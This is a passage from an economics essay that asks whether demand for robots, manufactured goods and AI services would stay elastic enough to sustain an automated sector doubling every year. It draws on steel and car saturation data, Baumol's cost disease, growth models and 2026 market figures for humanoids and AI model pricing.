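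E is also likely to change as robots spread. In the model that Adachi and colleagues use, with the range of tasks that robots can do held fixed, it works out as

E = (1 − *s*) × *σ* + *s* × *ε*

Here *s* is the share of robots in a product's cost, *σ* measures how readily producers substitute robot work for other inputs, and *ε* is the price elasticity of demand for the product. While robots are a tiny share of costs, E is close to *σ*. But if robots have replaced all the workers in a factory, and its other costs are materials and land that no robot can replace, *σ* is close to zero. If robots make up 20 percent of that factory's costs and *ε* is 1.5, E is only about 0.3, because a one percent cut in the price of robots lowers the product's price by only 0.2 percent.

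If robots also mined the ore and made the materials, their share of the total cost would rise toward 100 percent and E would approach *ε*. Demand for robots would then be about as elastic as demand for the things they make. The robot sector's growth would therefore depend on how many more houses, cars and other goods people wanted.

### The humanoid market in 2026

Of the robots now on sale, humanoids come closest to a general replacement for human workers. *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026) reports the IFR's first count of them, which found that makers sold about 7,000 worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional service use. *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (China Daily, 2026) cites an estimate by the data firm GGII of 14,400 shipments in China alone. The IFR excludes consumer and military models, which may explain part of the difference. Bank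 of America expects shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, almost doubling every year.

Humanoid prices have fallen rapidly. Unitree, one of the largest makers, sold its humanoids for an average of 593,000 yuan in 2023, 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 差评, in *宇树要上市了，它是怎么赚到钱的* (2026), estimates that Unitree sold about five humanoids in 2023 and reports more than 5,500 for 2025. Taken at face value, these figures imply an E of about 5.5. But Unitree had switched to a smaller, cheaper model and was selling to first-time buyers, whose purchases are weak evidence of how many robots they will want once they own some.

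Unitree can't keep cutting prices at this rate unless its costs fall faster. China Daily reports that its average cost of making a humanoid fell from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200 in 2025, so nearly all of the price cut came out of the company's margin. Another cut of the same percentage would lower the price to about 47,000 yuan, below the 2025 cost. Unitree already makes more than 90 percent of its core components itself.

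So far, revenue has risen as prices have fallen. Unitree's revenue, including from robot dogs, rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.70 billion in 2025, according to its listing announcement (宇树科技, 2026). Growth then slowed to 48.5 percent year over year in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the slowdown to its larger size, cooling enthusiasm for the industry and fiercer competition, the news agency 香港中通社 reports in *宇樹科技發布科創板上市公告書* (2026).

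Unitree's revenue rose by 70 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but its profit fell by 17 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%* (2026). Profit fell mainly because of a 250 percent rise in research spending, much of it on AI models. The share of revenue left after production costs also fell, from 58.4 percent in the first quarter to 50.6 percent in the third, according to calculations in Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026), a review of the same results.

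UBTech, a competitor, sells far more expensive machines. In the first half of 2026 it sold 921 full-size humanoids for 590 million yuan (中财网, *人形机器人中报爆发 宇树优必选订单翻倍放量*, 2026), or about 640,000 yuan each. UBTech's total revenue doubled to 1.27 billion yuan, but it made an operating loss of 279 million yuan. Inventories grew by 71 percent at UBTech and 82 percent at Unitree in those six months, according to the business outlet 甲子光年 (*同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？*, 2026). The companies may be preparing for larger orders, or they may be building robots faster than they can sell them.

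The makers' suppliers are cutting prices too. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that competition has halved the cost of humanoid hands, but that the cost of precision parts has been harder to cut. If that pattern lasts, precision parts will make up a growing share of a robot's cost.

AsiaOne's *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026) reports that China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025 and that its government publicly warned of a bubble that year. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup that charges about $99,000 per robot, had roughly 1,000 orders and said it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026. Morgan Stanley put Chinese orders for humanoids in 2025 at more than 2 billion yuan, many of them from state-owned companies that wanted robots for power plants, data centers or entertainment.

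### Weak demand for robots that cannot yet do the work

Many of these robots do no productive work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect AI training data. Carmakers, among the first industrial customers, are testing anywhere from a few to tens of them per plant.

In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), Reuters describes a robot training center in Liuzhou. The regional government paid UBTech $18 million to supply the center with humanoids and related equipment. The center has more than 100 robots, and a dozen trainers guide some of them through tasks such as packaging noodles and making coffee. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics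 company, called much of what people see "dancing disguised as working." The center aims to sell the resulting training data to factories, but it depends on subsidies, and three of its staff saw no clear path to profit.

Binder gives the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 as about $13,500. If it could do just $3 worth of useful work an hour around the clock, it would pay for itself in about six months, and carmakers would buy far more than a few dozen. Ordinary industrial robots cost about $31,000 each, based on dividing the IFR's $16.7 billion by the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024. That is close to the price in Binder's example, yet the IFR expects installations to grow by only about 7 percent a year between 2026 and 2029. Robots at this price do not sell by the hundred million, because they can do only a small part of what a worker does.

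The 2026 market is therefore weak evidence about demand for capable robots. If better AI let the same machines do ordinary factory work, demand could jump without further price cuts. But today's sales growth may not last, even if the technology keeps improving slowly, because laboratories, training centers and dance shows need a limited number of robots.

If demand for fully capable robots were weak, factories would have no more work worth giving to another robot, even though it could do the job. The price of an hour of robot work would fall toward the cost of electricity and repairs, and owners would leave working robots idle or put off replacing old ones.

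## Manufactured goods and buildings: how much more people would want

An automated sector could also sell the things its robots make, such as houses, cars, appliances and hospitals. Billions of people have far fewer of these than they would like. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

A sector that doubled its output every year would reach ten times today's output in about 3.3 years if it started at today's level, or in ten years if it started at 1 percent of that level. It would take longer if part of the output were reinvested in expansion. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of what it makes would double every 20 months. If its total output started at today's level, the half that went to people would reach ten times today's output in a little over seven years.

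The unmet need is enormous, but at this pace it would last years rather than decades, even if everyone could afford to buy. After that, sales could keep doubling only if people who already lived like wealthy Americans wanted twice as much every year.

### Where steel and car ownership level off

Steel is a convenient measure of how many physical things people have, because it goes into buildings, vehicles, machines and appliances. The amount in use is a better measure than annual sales, because a bridge serves people for decades. Müller, Wang and Duval (2011), in *Patterns of Iron Use in Societal Evolution*, modeled the iron in use in six industrialized countries. The amount had leveled off at about 8 to 12 tons per person in the United States, France and the United Kingdom, but not yet in Japan or Canada. The world average was 2.7 tons per person.

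Pauliuk, Wang and Müller (2013), in *Steel all over the world*, extended the method to about 200 countries and the years 1700 to 2008. They started from each country's iron and steel production, then adjusted for trade and manufacturing losses to find how much steel went into use each year. They estimated how much left use either from an assumed lifetime for each type of product or from the scrap that steelmakers consumed. The stock in use is the difference between the two flows, added up over the years. It was about 13 tons per person in countries where it had stopped growing or nearly stopped.

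The last column below divides each stock by the lifetime in their basic scenario, which gives the steel needed each year just to replace what wears out.

| Use | Tons per person at saturation | Lifetime in years | Yearly replacement per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 10 ± 2 | 75 | 133 kg |
| Transportation | 1.5 ± 0.7 | 20 | 75 kg |
| Machinery | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 30 | 43 kg |
| Appliances and other products | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 15 | 40 kg |
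| Total | 13 ± 2 | | about 290 kg |

Raising 8.2 billion people from 2.7 to 13 tons of steel each would take about 84 billion tons. The world now makes roughly 1.9 billion tons a year. If production doubled annually, the mills would make the full amount during the sixth year, when they could produce about 60 billion tons a year. After that, replacing steel that leaves use would take only 2.4 billion tons a year, a quarter more than the world makes today and about 4 percent of what the mills could make. The 84 billion tons is somewhat too high, because the 2.7-ton figure is two decades old and China has built a great deal since. Much of the replacement steel could come from scrap, since Pauliuk and colleagues assume that only about 30 percent of the steel leaving use is lost, and this would reduce how much iron ore the sector had to buy.

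The 13-ton figure is uncertain. If product lifetimes are 25 percent shorter than assumed, the lifetime method's estimate for the United States falls by 18 percent. When Pauliuk and colleagues used scrap consumption instead of lifetimes, fewer countries appeared to have leveled off. Some countries also kept adding steel at levels where others had stopped.

The reason the growth stopped is also unclear. Scientific American reported that the American figure had stayed at about 12 tons per person since 1980, and that Müller suspected substitution was part of the reason. If builders and carmakers were switching to other materials, people may have had enough steel without having enough buildings and cars. The plateau is also mostly evidence about what people do when they get richer, and weaker evidence about what they would do if a house or a car became ten times cheaper, which no rich country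 has experienced.

The gap between countries is easier to establish. Using the same estimates, the journalist Ed Conway reports in *The Best Datapoint of All* that the United States has 13.8 tons per person and most of sub-Saharan Africa has less than one. China had 3 to 5 tons in 2008, and Conway guesses that it now has about 7.

Cars show a similar pattern. *Vehicle Ownership and Income Growth, Worldwide* (Dargay, Gately and Sommer, 2007) fits an S-shaped curve to vehicle ownership and income in 45 countries between 1960 and 2002. Ownership rises slowly in poor countries and about twice as fast as income in middle-income ones, then flattens out at a saturation level. The paper lets this level differ between countries, with lower levels where people live closer together or mostly in cities. For the United States, it estimates a saturation level of 852 vehicles per 1,000 people.

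They predicted that China would have 390 million vehicles in 2030, nearly 20 times as many as in 2002. China already had 371 million automobiles at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *NEVs make up nearly half of China's newly registered automobiles* (2026), so it will probably reach 390 million before 2030. Its current fleet amounts to about 260 automobiles per 1,000 people, less than a third of the American saturation level. China took about 24 years to fill this much of its demand. A car industry that doubled its output every year would have filled it in a fraction of that time and would then have needed new customers.

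Policy partly determines the level at which people stop wanting more. Planetizen's *New Study Predicts Vehicle Travel Saturation Levels* reports that yearly driving per person leveled off at about 4,000 kilometers in Japan, 7,000 in Germany and 10,000 in Australia, depending on things like vehicle taxes and the quality of the alternatives. A government could presumably raise the limit by building more roads and cutting taxes on cars, but an industry that doubles annually would grow by a factor of two or three in less than two years.

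### New goods, larger homes and the limits of land and time

The usual argument against satiation is that people have always found new things to want. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that economic growth would free people from pressing economic cares within a century and leave them wondering how to use their leisure. Nordhaus (2017) points out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the century is nearly over and people show no sign of having had enough goods or leisure. Binder's tenfold figure does not include things that cheap production would make newly affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

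This is a good reason to doubt any fixed ceiling on what people want. But the new goods that upset Keynes's prediction arrived over most of a century, and wants would have to grow extraordinarily fast to keep up with a sector that doubles every year. If everyone decided to live and work in buildings with ten times as much steel, the stock at saturation would rise from 13 tons to about 103 tons per person, which is only three more doublings.

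Bigger homes also need land. In an invented example, a $400,000 home consists of a $240,000 building and a $160,000 plot. If robots cut the cost of building tenfold, the home costs $184,000, less than half as much as before, and many people will want a larger one or a second one. Another tenfold cut lowers the price by only 12 percent, to $162,400. By then buyers are mostly paying for the plot, so further cuts in building costs hardly matter to them. The price of land would probably also rise as buyers competed for it. Robots could build upward or open up cheap land by building roads and railways to it, but neither creates more plots in the places where people most want to live.

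Many goods also take time to use. A family with two drivers gets little from a third car, and the owner of a boat, a ski cabin and a piano can use only one at a time. Goods that need no attention from their owner, such as better insulation or stronger flood defenses, avoid this problem. So do machines that save time, though a household has a limited number of chores to hand over. Time therefore limits demand for gadgets and vehicles more than demand for buildings and infrastructure, which use most steel.

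### From quantities to spending

The steel and car figures measure physical quantities, but the sector's revenue depends on how people divide their spending between machine-made goods and everything else.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written here as *s*, describes how readily they switch. It is the percentage by which the quantity of machine-made goods rises relative to other goods when their relative price falls by one percent. (It is unrelated to the cost share called *s* in the formula for robot demand.) If machine-made goods start with a spending share *w*, and their relative price changes to *p* times its old level, the new share is

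*w* × *p*^(1−s) / (*w* × *p*^(1−s) + 1 − *w*)

Suppose machine-made goods start at 30 percent of spending and their relative price falls tenfold, so that *p* is 0.1. If *s* is 0.5, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.316, or 0.095, and their share of spending is 0.095 / 0.795, or about 12 percent. If *s* is 1.5, their share is about 58 percent. The table also shows the quantities bought and the results for a hundredfold price fall, with total spending and the prices of other goods held fixed.

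| *s* | Spending share after a tenfold price fall | Quantity bought | Spending share after a hundredfold price fall | Quantity bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 4-fold | 4% | 14-fold |
| 1 | 30% | 10-fold | 30% | 100-fold |
| 1.5 | 58% | 19-fold | 81% | 270-fold |

In the top row, people get four times as many goods and spend 60 percent less in total. They are clearly better off, and anyone counting houses and cars would see a boom, but the makers' revenue has fallen by 60 percent.

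The price elasticity of demand that goes with these numbers is

E = *w* + *s* × (1 − *w*)

At a 30 percent share, E is 0.65 when *s* is 0.5 and 1.35 when *s* is 1.5. It then gradually falls in both cases. When *s* is 0.5, E approaches 0.5 as the goods become a small part of spending. When *s* is 1.5, E approaches 1 as the goods become nearly all of spending.

If bought-in inputs make up 10 percent of the starting price, the tenfold fall brings the price to its floor. By then sales have gone through two doublings if *s* is 0.5 and a little over four if *s* is 1.5. So even when people switch readily to machine-made goods, the sector can keep doubling annually for about four years before it must either use fewer inputs or find richer buyers.

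The formula also assumes that rich and poor buyers divide their money in the same way at given prices. But the steel and car figures suggest that people who are already rich spend little of their extra income on more of the same goods. Where that is true, the share falls faster than in the table.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the case of low substitution in 1967. Suppose a factory worker starts making ten times as many chairs in a day, while a nurse still looks after the same number of patients. Hospitals must pay nurses enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work, so a day of nursing becomes more expensive relative to a chair. If people want about as much nursing as before and have little use for ten times as many chairs, they spend a growing share of their money on nursing. This effect is known as Baumol's *cost disease*. The products of industries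 with slow productivity growth become more expensive, and those industries take up a larger share of the economy. As farming became more productive, its products became cheaper and its share of the economy shrank.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to automation. In their model, machines make some kinds of goods and people make the rest, and the different kinds substitute poorly for each other. Let *β* be the fraction of kinds that machines make, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor. Then spending on machine-made goods, divided by spending on human-made goods, is

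(*β* / (1 − *β*))^(1/s) × (*K* / *L*)^((s−1)/s)

When machines take over new kinds of goods, *β* rises, and so does the share of spending that goes to machine-made goods. Adding machines makes these goods cheaper, and with *s* below 1, their share falls. At an *s* of 0.5, doubling the machines per worker halves the ratio.

This makes it hard for a sector that doubles every year to keep its share of spending. Suppose machines start out making half of all kinds of goods and capital per worker then doubles annually for ten years. With an *s* of 0.5, machines would have to be making 97 percent of all kinds of goods by the end to keep their original share. The sector's share would collapse if it only built more houses and cars, but might hold steady if it expanded into cooking, nursing and teaching. New lines of business would therefore be worth more to the sector than additional output in the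 old ones.

In one of Aghion and colleagues' scenarios, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human work every year. Almost everything is eventually automated, yet machine-made goods settle at about a third of GDP and workers still earn about two thirds. Goods that were automated early keep losing share, and newly automated ones make up for it. Aghion and colleagues say they don't know enough about how automation proceeds to tell which of these two effects will be larger. In a newer model, from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the share of spending that goes to AI rises with AI's productivity for as long as AI is still taking over work from people, but by less and less.

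Poor substitution also limits how much buyers gain from abundance. With an *s* of 0.5 and a starting share of 30 percent, even an unlimited supply of machine-made goods would raise the total value people get from all goods by at most 43 percent (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), if the supply of everything else stayed the same. Economists call the things that stay scarce *weak links*.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to estimate how much weak links will slow growth. Their weak links are tasks within production rather than goods that consumers buy, but the logic is the same. They find that in the United States, the productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If the set of automated tasks had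 stayed as it was in 1950, nearly all of the growth in business productivity since then, beyond what came from adding workers and capital, would not have happened.

They then project that growth will speed up for at least 75 years and eventually reach 5 percent a year or more, but very slowly at first. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. They consider three endings. In one, machines take over all tasks and growth explodes. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at them. In the third, the split of income between capital and labor stays constant. Output per person is much the same in all three for the next 75 years.

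These numbers are shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks were automated at different dates by asking ChatGPT, which they call the weak link in their results, and they warn that the numbers are likely to change. More importantly, they calibrate the future pace of automation to the past, whereas an industrial explosion begins with AI that can do nearly all work within a few years. Inventing new goods would not obviously change the results. Jones and Tonetti tried adding new varieties of goods, and the model became much more complicated but made many of the same predictions.

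*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, although tasks in its model also depend on one another. In the model, data improves machines, output is invested in more machines, and growth becomes infinite in finite time. This can happen because a sufficiently improved machine can fully replace a person in any task, so no task remains a bottleneck. Much therefore depends on whether there is any work that people either must do or want other people to do.

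Binder accepts that people may still want humans to do some work, such as babysitting and singing, and that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods. But he argues that a machine economy doesn't need these services to build another steel mill. He is right about physical output, and his point is compatible with Jones and Tonetti, who measure output by its value. However, it doesn't help the robot sector much if it still buys copper. If the mine's owners mostly want nursing and live music from people, they will ask for more and more robots per ton of copper.

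### Nordhaus's tests and the newer data

Data on consumer spending offer some evidence on whether substitution is high or low. Nordhaus compared changes in price with changes in spending across 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, as Baumol would have expected, whereas elastic demand would have increased their share. This shift slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

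The test relies on technology having caused the price changes. If people instead came to want a category more, its price and the spending on it might rise together, making demand look less elastic than it is. Still, 80 years of data on nearly everything people buy is the broadest evidence available, and it suggests that machine-made goods as a whole would bring in less revenue as they got cheaper, even if people bought more of them.

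Information goods were an exception. Nordhaus grouped six categories, including telephones, internet services and computing equipment, and found that their combined share of spending rose in every period while their prices fell. But individually, the categories did not show consistently elastic demand. Rising incomes, or new products within each category, could have raised the share even if lower prices had little effect.

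Nordhaus also looked for signs that production was shifting toward information technology fast enough to cause a *singularity*, defined as economic growth above 20 percent a year. Two of his six tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of national income was rising by almost half a percentage point a year, and software and other information capital were a growing share of all capital. At those rates, a singularity was about a century or more away. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and the other three tests were negative or ambiguous.

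AI has improved greatly since then, but the economic data have changed much less. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds other measures. As of July 2026, it had found no decisive evidence of a transformation in its 12 indicators. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets both got the highest rating, but an indicator can get that rating by continuing an old upward trend, because the lab compares each one with its level in 2010. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, tracked labor's share of business income through the first quarter of 2026 and concluded that the fall many people expect from AI had not happened yet.

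Estimates of recent productivity growth differ. The lab sees no break from recent levels, but Fortune (2026) reports that its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rise looks like the one after the 2009 recession, when firms got by with fewer workers, rather than the boom of the late 1990s, when output itself sped up.

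Investment has moved toward information goods far more clearly than consumption has. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice the 2025 figure. Wachter and Wachter observe in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The firms are therefore betting that customers will spend a much larger share of their money on AI, but their investment is not yet evidence that customers are doing so.

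All of this is measured in money, but the lab's physical indicators have moved little. Total energy use is growing at close to its historical average rate, and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than its historical average. The lab also tracks the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting every supplier back to the mine. That share would be 100 percent if machines could reproduce themselves without paid labor, but it has been flat or slightly falling. All the spending data so far therefore come from an economy in which people still do much of the work and prices have never fallen as fast as they would if output doubled every year.

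## AI services: whether usage grows faster than prices fall

An automated sector with its own data centers could also sell the work of AI models, such as writing software, answering customers or drafting contracts. These are information goods, whose share of spending rose in Nordhaus's data even as their prices fell.

AI services are a good product for a sector short of copper and bearings, because an additional hour of AI work takes mostly computing time and electricity, while every additional robot contains purchased parts. Building a data center requires metal, chips and land, but the chips can then serve customers almost anywhere within seconds, for years. Better software also lets existing chips do more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that faster code had helped to cut the cost of serving a model by 20 percent.

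Suppose bought-in inputs make up 2 percent of the price of an AI service, instead of 30 percent as in the robot example. With an E of 1.1, sales could grow 74-fold before the price fell to the cost of those inputs, compared with 3.8-fold for robots, but revenue would rise by only 48 percent. The sector would use that revenue mainly to buy copper and land for its factories, so a low input share would help it little unless demand is clearly elastic.

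### Falling prices and rising revenue

The cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye took five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

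Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

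The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. If its customers had kept buying the same service at one thirteenth of the price, they would have had to buy about 39 times as much. Revenue growth then seems to have stalled. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. With prices falling 13-fold a year, flat revenue would still mean usage grew by half in those two months.

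But customers change which models they buy. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sellers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed about the same during 2025, because they moved to better models. In January, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on an index that combines several tests; in December, it came from one scoring 0.44.

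Customers also give models longer tasks, and newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each task uses more tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the effect using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. In the September 2026 version, the price of the same model fell by about 10 percent a year, and the price at constant quality fell by about 52 percent. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because tokens per task rose faster than the price per token fell.

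The table shows what a tripling of revenue would imply under each of these price measures. The last column gives the E at which lower prices alone would explain the tripling.

| Price measure | Fall in one year | Growth in usage if revenue triples | E needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% | 39-fold | 1.4 |
| Posted price at constant quality (Zhu) | 52% | 6.2-fold | 2.5 |
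| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | 10% | 3.3-fold | 12 |
| Cost of a completed task (Zhu) | none | 3-fold | no value fits |

An E of 12 is not believable, and the last row has no price cut for customers to respond to. Much of OpenAI's growth probably came from better models and new customers, so its revenue is weak evidence about E. Many of its customers also pay a flat monthly subscription, which doesn't change when tokens get cheaper.

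The quality adjustment is uncertain. When Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by two thirds of the original decline.

### Measured responses to price cuts

Demirer and colleagues estimated E directly. They used open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, because several companies often sell access to the same model at different prices. Their data contain 32,539 observations, each giving one seller's price and usage for one model on one day.

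A simple comparison across all models gives an E of 0.55, but this mixes the effects of price and quality, since better models cost more and attract more users. Comparing sellers of the same model raises the figure to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in a model's popularity, is 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.68 to 1.54. If the price fell 13-fold, revenue would rise by a third at an E of 1.11, fall by more than half at 0.68 and quadruple at 1.54.

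For the whole market, even 1.11 is probably too high. A customer who switches to a cheaper seller adds to that seller's sales without using more AI. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. They think price cuts could still do so over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI and the number of tokens sold has grown enormously. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a separate analysis of OpenRouter data, also finds an E of almost exactly one, and finds that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in usage within a single model.

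Large price cuts in the summer of 2026 provide a different kind of evidence. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions (the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna). From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter customers got Terra and Luna at half price. On July 30, OpenAI cut its list prices by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna, and Amazon's cloud service did the same, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Together, the discounts made Terra 60 percent cheaper and Luna 90 percent cheaper on OpenRouter for most of this period.

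OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, whose price stayed the same, rose 11 percent. These figures imply an E of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Customers spent more than twice as much on Terra as before and about 1.4 times as much on Luna.

Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because all three versions had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began. Some also came from competitors. OpenRouter calculates that Terra and Luna took about three quarters of their market share gains from other developers. But total use of those developers' models still rose slightly, so at least some of the additional usage was probably new.

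When the half-price offer ended, both models' prices doubled, though they stayed below their July levels. Yet average daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the offer. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, so those who stayed must have been unusually large customers. Firms that try a model while it is cheap may need weeks to build it into their products, and comparing daily prices and sales would miss this delayed effect.

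New models provide some further evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers used it in place of its predecessor, almost token for token. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was less capable than the best models of the time but fast and cheap, and Demirer and colleagues found that total usage grew as use of the model grew. This suggests that customers had work they wanted done but would not pay the older prices for.

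### What could make demand inelastic

The economist Luis Garicano argued on an Epoch AI podcast that error-prone AI is limited by the time a person needs to check its work. Suppose a model reviews a contract for $1 and a lawyer then spends 20 minutes checking the result, which costs $50. If the price of the AI falls 13-fold, the total cost drops from $51 to about $50.08. The customer saves less than 2 percent and has little reason to order more reviews, so the AI seller loses about nine tenths of its revenue. Once the model can work alone, its price is nearly the whole cost of a review, and the same price cut could bring in many new customers. Garicano expects a sudden jump at that point in each profession.

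Some costs remain even when nobody checks the work. *The Headless Firm* (2026) defines the cost of letting an AI agent carry out a task as the cost of computing plus the expected cost of errors. A 1 percent chance of a $500 mistake adds $5 to the cost of each contract review, and cheaper tokens do not directly reduce that $5. They may reduce it indirectly, because the buyer can afford to have the model check its own work several times. These extra checks could sustain demand for computing even if the number of contracts stayed the same.

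Adopting AI also has costs that don't depend on the price of tokens, such as adapting software, training staff and finding out which tasks the model does well. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that these upfront costs are hard to recover unless a firm can use the system on a large scale. In a later version of their paper, quoted in *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues write that applications that turn AI models into usable products are still at an early stage outside a few industries. Regulation can slow adoption further. Garicano points out that an AI can propose any number of new proteins, but regulators still have to approve each medicine, and that bar associations might insist on a lawyer's signature for every house sale.

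The need for physical work could also hold back demand for AI services. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance less than the digital parts. A drug company that can test 100 compounds a year gains little from a model that designs a million. An automated sector might solve this problem itself, since its robots could build and run more laboratories. Selling robots would then increase demand for AI services.

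For some tasks, customers already seem to have all the AI ability they need. On OpenRouter, people who want translations use models that score 0.32 on average, although the best available models score above 0.7. They pay $0.17 per million input tokens, while people who want their websites to rank higher in search results pay $1.40. Lower prices will increase revenue from translation only if people translate far more text.

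Garicano imagines the extreme case, in which AI provides medical and legal advice for free. People would benefit enormously, especially where doctors are scarce, but the advice would bring in no revenue and disappear from GDP. Customers would spend the money they saved on other things, such as plumbing, and Garicano expects the prices of those things to rise at first.

### Office work and AI agents

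The largest potential source of revenue for AI services is office workers' pay. If office workers earn half of the world's wages, their pay totals about $30 trillion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue is less than 0.2 percent of that, and could triple every year for almost six years before matching it. As with robots, the potential revenue falls as the work gets cheaper.

AI has so far replaced only a little of this work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own offices. None met its standard for employees. If later models meet such standards, they could take over whole jobs, and employers would compare their price with a salary. AI developers' revenue could then jump without any price cut, so new abilities may matter more to them than lower prices.

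AI agents could also remove the limit that human attention sets on usage. A person can read only so many answers a day, but an agent can send thousands of requests to other agents without anyone reading them. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the number of people who use AI almost daily has more than doubled, but that number cannot double many more times. Computing capacity limits the number of agents instead, and Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion could soon run at once if they used cheap models. In another Epoch AI article, Jason Li and Lynette Bye ask whether there will be enough work for them, since the data centers now under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers.

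When an AI agent hires ten other agents, usage rises, but the customer pays for them. Demand for agents, like demand for robots, is derived demand. It ultimately depends on how much more software, advice and design work people want to buy. Agents that work for the AI developer bring in no sales revenue. OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents is rising steeply, and the chips running those agents are not being used to serve customers.

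### Open-weight competitors and who keeps the revenue

Open-weight models push the price of AI down toward the cost of running it, without reducing demand for AI. The number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year, and most of the newcomers offer open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar measured ability.

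For a long time, this did surprisingly little harm to the developers of closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, though they cost six times as much as open ones. Customers may pay more for reliability, privacy or abilities that tests don't measure. The advantage of closed models has since shrunk. According to Forkast, a CNBC investigation in July 2026 found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, accounted for 46 percent of the tokens that American businesses used on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users are mostly startups and app developers, who are probably more sensitive to price than large companies.

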